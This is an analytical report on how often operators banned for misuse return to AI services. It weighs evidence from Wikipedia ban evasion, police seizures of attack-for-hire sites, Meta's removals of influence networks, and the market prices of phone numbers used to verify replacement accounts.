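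Developers could estimate their chance of noticing a return by comparing two ways of detecting returns, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose a developer identifies 20 returning operators in a year from behavioural signatures and ten from other companies' tips, with five operators in both groups. The signatures caught half of the operators in the tips, so they might catch half of all returning operators, which would mean about 40 in total. This works only if the two methods are independent. Careless operators are probably easier to find by either method, in which case the true total is higher than 40.

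A developer could also run a test in which staff imitate banned operators on new accounts. If its investigators noticed 20 out of 100, the chance of noticing a returning operator would be about 20%, provided the staff behaved like real operators. Staff who know how the detection works might avoid it more easily than real operators do, and those who have never run a scam might imitate one badly.

For outsiders to calculate a return rate, a developer would have to publish:

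- the number of operators it banned in a given period, and how it decided which accounts belonged to the same operator;
- the number it saw return within a fixed time, such as 90 days or a year, with failed attempts listed separately;
- the number of supposed returns that turned out to be somebody else;
- its estimate of the chance of noticing a return, and how it made that estimate.

The time between each return and the next ban would also help, since an operator who loses a new account within an hour gains much less than one who keeps it for a year. Figures for state-linked operators, scammers and resellers should be separate, because a developer may recognise a returning propagandist by their website but have no such clue for a malware developer who discards each account after one conversation.

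A developer has a reasonable argument for keeping secret its chance of noticing a return, because a low figure might encourage banned operators to try again. Annual counts of bans and recognised returns would reveal much less, since they wouldn't show which habits had exposed the returning operators. If the developer also removed its false matches, readers could calculate a minimum return rate from those counts.

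## Measured effects of bans and takedowns on other online services

AI developers don't appear to publish how many banned operators return, but researchers have measured what happens after bans and takedowns on other services. They have studied vandals on Wikipedia, websites that sell cyberattacks, propaganda networks on social media, and the market for phone numbers used to register fake accounts.

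A social media ban can take away more than an AI ban does, because the user loses followers and a history that may have taken months to build, while an AI account holds little that its user can't copy to a new one. However, heavy use of an AI model costs money, and the model can refuse a harmful request from any account.

### Ban evasion on Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets people open accounts without giving personal details, so a banned user can easily start again. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied users who did. They began with 18,707 groups of accounts, each of which Wikipedia's moderators had linked to one person or organisation. Within each group, they paired an account created after a ban, where one existed, with the account banned most recently before its creation. They analysed the earliest such pair in a group, for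 a total of 8,551 pairs.

Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban, although some took more than a year. The new accounts were active for a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the old ones, but in 32% of pairs the new account lasted longer.

Evaders tended to return to the same subjects. On average, an evader's old and new accounts had both edited 12% of the pages that either had edited, compared with 0.01% when the researchers paired the old account with an unrelated banned one. Evaders whose new accounts outlasted their old ones returned to the same pages slightly more than other evaders did, but they chose less similar usernames and swore less.

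Niverthi and colleagues then tested whether a simple statistical model could detect evaders by comparing new accounts with banned ones. Given an evader and an ordinary newcomer who had each made three edits, the model would score the evader higher about 85% of the time. In a separate test, the model had to find an evader's previous account among about 50 banned ones, and its top five choices included the right one 99% of the time.

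The model was less accurate (78%) at predicting which banned users would return. The best predictor was how much they had done before the ban. Those who returned had been active for a median of 18 days, compared with four hours for the others.

These tests were easier than a moderator's job. The list of 50 always included the right account, whereas a moderator doesn't know whether a newcomer has been banned before. Evaders are also rare among new users. If they opened one in every 1,000 new accounts, a model with a score of 85% might catch two-thirds of them but also flag 15% of everyone else, or more than 200 innocent accounts for every evader it caught.

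A more basic weakness is that the data include only evaders whom moderators caught. Moderators use similar behaviour as evidence, so the data probably miss evaders who changed subject and style. The study also leaves out people who came back and behaved well. It therefore can't supply a return rate and may exaggerate how closely evaders' new accounts resemble their old ones. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit statistic that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders.

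Later research on Wikipedia has mostly concerned sockpuppets, accounts that one person secretly runs alongside others. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected 23,610 investigations and set a more realistic test by letting their model learn from only one account in each group before it had to identify the rest. They trained it on thousands of earlier investigations to adapt quickly to a new suspect, and it flagged accounts more precisely than standard models did. But its writing samples were the short notes that editors attach to their changes, and Wikipedia administrators still decided cases by hand.

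*FISSION* (2026), a study of bot detection, used a much larger set of 132,890 Wikipedia sockpuppets. The data don't record which accounts belonged to the same person, so some people's accounts may have been split between the training and test data, which would make recognition look easier than it is. The main experiments also left out accounts with fewer than ten edits, which excluded half of the sockpuppets.

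An AI developer has more evidence than Niverthi and colleagues, who chose not to use network addresses or other private data. But a large developer also has far more banned accounts to compare with each new account.

The Wikipedia results should apply best to operators whose work ties them to one subject, such as Stop News, which kept writing for the same imitation news sites. They provide little evidence about someone like the ScopeCreep malware developer, who asked one question per account. Unlike a Wikipedia vandal, who has to return to the page they want to change, an AI user can ask for the same help in many ways.

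### Police seizures of attack-for-hire websites

Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it slows down or stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and some customers use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then in operation. American authorities seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. British and Dutch police also took part in the campaign.

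For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police. This let them host the page that people saw when they visited a seized address, and count the visits. They also checked 207 booters every Monday for two years. To measure attacks, they compared the totals that booters published with records from a security company and from two networks of decoy machines.

| | December 2022 seizures | May 2023 seizures |
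|---|---|---|
| Booters affected | 48 | 11, including nine from December |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Worldwide attacks | Fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks | No clear change |

Booters that returned at new web addresses after the December seizures received 80–90% fewer visits than the seized addresses had, even though most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones. The number of attacks still recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken over the business, or that customers found other methods. Many customers already knew of other booters, since a quarter of the network addresses that visited one seized site also visited another.

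The measured fall in attacks may be partly seasonal. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sets of records also show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of the takedown's effect as an upper bound.

Most of the booters seized in May 2023 had already returned after an earlier seizure, while 23 of the original 48 had never come back. The operators most willing to quit had left, so the police were dealing with the more committed ones. The table therefore doesn't show that operators had learned to ignore seizures. The same could happen on an AI service. If half of all operators give up after their first ban, the rest may still return after every later one, and a single return rate for all operators would be inaccurate for both groups.

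Police had also seized 15 booter addresses in December 2018. Attacks recovered after about six weeks that time too, so seizing four times as many addresses in 2022 and 2023 didn't make the effect last longer. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) that one of the 2018 booters had registered a spare address six months before the seizure. The spare address entered a list of the world's million most popular websites three days after the seizure, and customers could log in there with their old passwords. Alibaba's second pool of Claude accounts served the same purpose as this spare address.

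Frightening customers may work better than closing the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, known as booters, at least for a while. Between December 2017 and June 2018, British police bought search advertisements warning that these attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks on other countries rose, but that the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. In the later campaign, police also set up fake booters that warned people who registered. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits over two months before interest faded. AI developers can also warn users, but a warning from a company is less alarming than one from the police.

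A booter resembles an AI reseller more than it resembles a hacker with a ChatGPT account. But customers have to find a booter again after police seize its web address, while a reseller keeps its website and name when Anthropic bans its accounts. The large loss of visitors is therefore better evidence of what might follow a seizure like the one in Microsoft's Storm-2139 lawsuit than of the effect of ordinary bans.

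The six-week recovery can't be applied to AI services either. Vu and colleagues could count attacks no matter which booter had sold them, but nobody has a comparable count of the scam messages or malware that people produce with all AI models combined. Without one, nobody could tell whether a large round of AI bans had reduced the worldwide total for a month or not at all.

### Influence networks after removal from social media

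Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported on covert influence operations since 2017. It removes all the accounts and pages in a network together. Meta's *Security* page says this makes it harder for the operators to come back. Meta also keeps looking for accounts linked to networks it has already removed, according to its *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*.

Meta first reported on Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that uses imitation news websites, in 2022. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the campaign's daily activity stopped suddenly in late January 2026 and resumed in March, targeting Hungary before an election. By late May it was targeting France and Germany again, but no longer Israel. Meta doesn't explain the pause, so there is little reason to attribute it to enforcement.

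Organisations behind Doppelganger have also started smaller campaigns with different methods. One used 51 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages to try to influence Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. Its Facebook pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400. Meta concludes that disruption displaces such threats but rarely eliminates them. It also believes steady pressure has lowered the quality of Doppelganger's work and reduced its reach. Meta says its systems typically block the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them.

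Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes a Russian network of ten accounts and pages that promoted invented media brands. After Meta removed the network, its operators apparently moved to other apps and created another brand. Many networks prepare for removal by running their own websites, which social media companies cannot close. Meta has published more than 6,000 web addresses used by one network, Doppelganger.

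Meta is reporting on its own performance here, and outsiders can check only parts of it. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* notes that independent researchers don't know how companies find these networks or what their automatic filters miss. Meta has described how Doppelganger's operators tried new versions of an ad after Meta's filters blocked one, but readers can't tell how often a version got through.

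Some outside evidence supports Meta's judgement of who was responsible for the campaigns, but it doesn't measure what the removals achieved. The US Justice Department has also linked Doppelganger to the two Russian organisations that Meta holds responsible for the smaller campaigns. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think-tank, exposed a fake research institute in Moldova before Meta reported on the network behind it.

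Stanford's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* discusses 90 X accounts that Meta had connected to networks it removed in 2023. Meta could delete the networks' Facebook posts but not the X accounts. Some of the Facebook posts contained "RT", the X abbreviation for a repost, which suggested that the operators had copied them from X.

A more direct test is to buy fake activity and see whether a platform removes it. The research centre NATO StratCom COE did this on several platforms for *Social Media Manipulation 2024*. X removed half of the fake accounts that the researchers identified, which they considered good progress, but most platforms struggled. The researchers bought from commercial sellers of fake engagement, so state propagandists with carefully built accounts might be better or worse at avoiding removal.

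The evidence on Spamouflage is weaker. In 2023, Meta described this Chinese campaign as the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation. It was still active when OpenAI reported on it in May 2024, but that doesn't show how much it may have shrunk after losing accounts on Facebook.

Meta's experience is a better guide to whether propagandists will persist after an AI ban than to how much the ban will harm them, because they keep their followers when they lose an AI account. If Doppelganger's organisers keep returning to Facebook after years of losing accounts and advertisements there, losing a ChatGPT account is unlikely to discourage them.

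### The price of a replacement account

Online services often make new users enter a code sent to a phone number, partly to stop people opening unlimited accounts for free. Vendors get around this by selling the use of a number for a single verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes a daily index of their prices. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and calculate the index from four at any one time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the academic paper behind the index, covers more than 500 services and 197 countries.

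In the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, compared with 26 cents for an American number, 10 cents for a British one and 8 cents for a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification, but the many other differences between countries may also affect prices.

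Verification prices also depend on the service, averaging 10 cents worldwide for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. WhatsApp shows users' phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no such link to elections. On those services, operators can use a number from one country for a campaign in another.

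AI accounts are more like Facebook accounts in this respect. Readers of an AI-written article never see the phone number behind the ChatGPT account, so an operator can choose the cheapest number that the developer accepts. At the index's average prices, a Russian operator would pay 2 cents more for a British number than for a Russian one. If Britain made its numbers expensive, the operator could buy one from another supported country.

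The advertised price can be higher or lower than the actual cost of a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which services can recognise more easily. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and 29 cents at the higher one.

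An operator can also use one number for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give a formula for this:

cost per account = price of the number ÷ accounts per number + other costs per account

If a phone number costs 26 cents and each account has another 5 cents of costs, an account with its own number costs 31 cents, while one of five accounts sharing a number costs about 10 cents. Using older published prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate that estimates which ignore sharing overstate the operator's costs by 1.6 to 4.3 times. They cite a study of Google in which numbers shared by five or more accounts were used for 58% of the abusive accounts.

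The proposed remedy is to limit how many accounts can share a phone number. A strict enough limit removes the discount from reusing a number, at no extra cost to an honest person with one account. An AI developer could apply the same limit, although it might affect a family or small company that shares a phone.

Governments can act on the phone numbers. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025 Britain passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards for this business, but the law had not taken effect when the university described the index in December. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that the use of disposable phone numbers to create fake accounts had grown since 2018, from thousands of messages a year to millions. Google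 and Facebook were still sending codes to such numbers.

The Cambridge index measures asking prices, not sales, and a verification is only one part of a working account. An older account may be worth more than a new one. In 2026, Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts created in Pakistan, which somebody had probably stored so they would look established when used. AI operators have less reason to store accounts, because their audiences can't see how old their AI accounts are, but a developer may still watch new accounts more closely.

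For AI services, these prices mainly set a lower limit on the cost of an account pool. Replacing 1,000 free accounts that need only a British number would cost about $100. If each account also needed a hypothetical $20 subscription, the phone numbers would be less than 1% of the total cost. For paid accounts, payment and identity checks can therefore matter much more than phone checks, unless the operator uses stolen cards or trial credits.

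### Refusals, early detection and other models

Because Meta runs an AI assistant as well as social networks, it can observe hackers before they reach Facebook users. Over about a month, it analysed the prompts to Meta AI that its hacking classifier had flagged. Nearly 92% concerned code for exploiting software flaws, and about 1% concerned hiding an attack from security software. Meta infers that most of these users were still preparing. But the figures depend on what the classifier is designed to detect, and Meta acknowledges that they don't cover all misuse.

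The effect of a ban at this stage depends on the user's abilities. Meta found that many of the users it acted against had little skill and relied on the model to make up for it. When the model refused them, they kept trying different tricks in the same session. Such users may lose more from a ban than an experienced programmer would, and a new account doesn't help them if the model refuses again.

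Banned operators can also try another company's model, and the comparison with other services is weakest here. Niverthi and colleagues cite research on users who moved to Gab, a smaller network, after Twitter banned them for toxic behaviour. These users became more active but lost their audience. An operator who moves from ChatGPT to a local model doesn't lose an audience by switching, and no company can ban them from the local model.

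A banned vandal has to return to Wikipedia to keep changing it, but a propagandist banned from one AI service can get the 100 comments they need from any competent model. Banned AI operators may therefore return to the same service less often than banned Wikipedia editors do, while doing no less harm.
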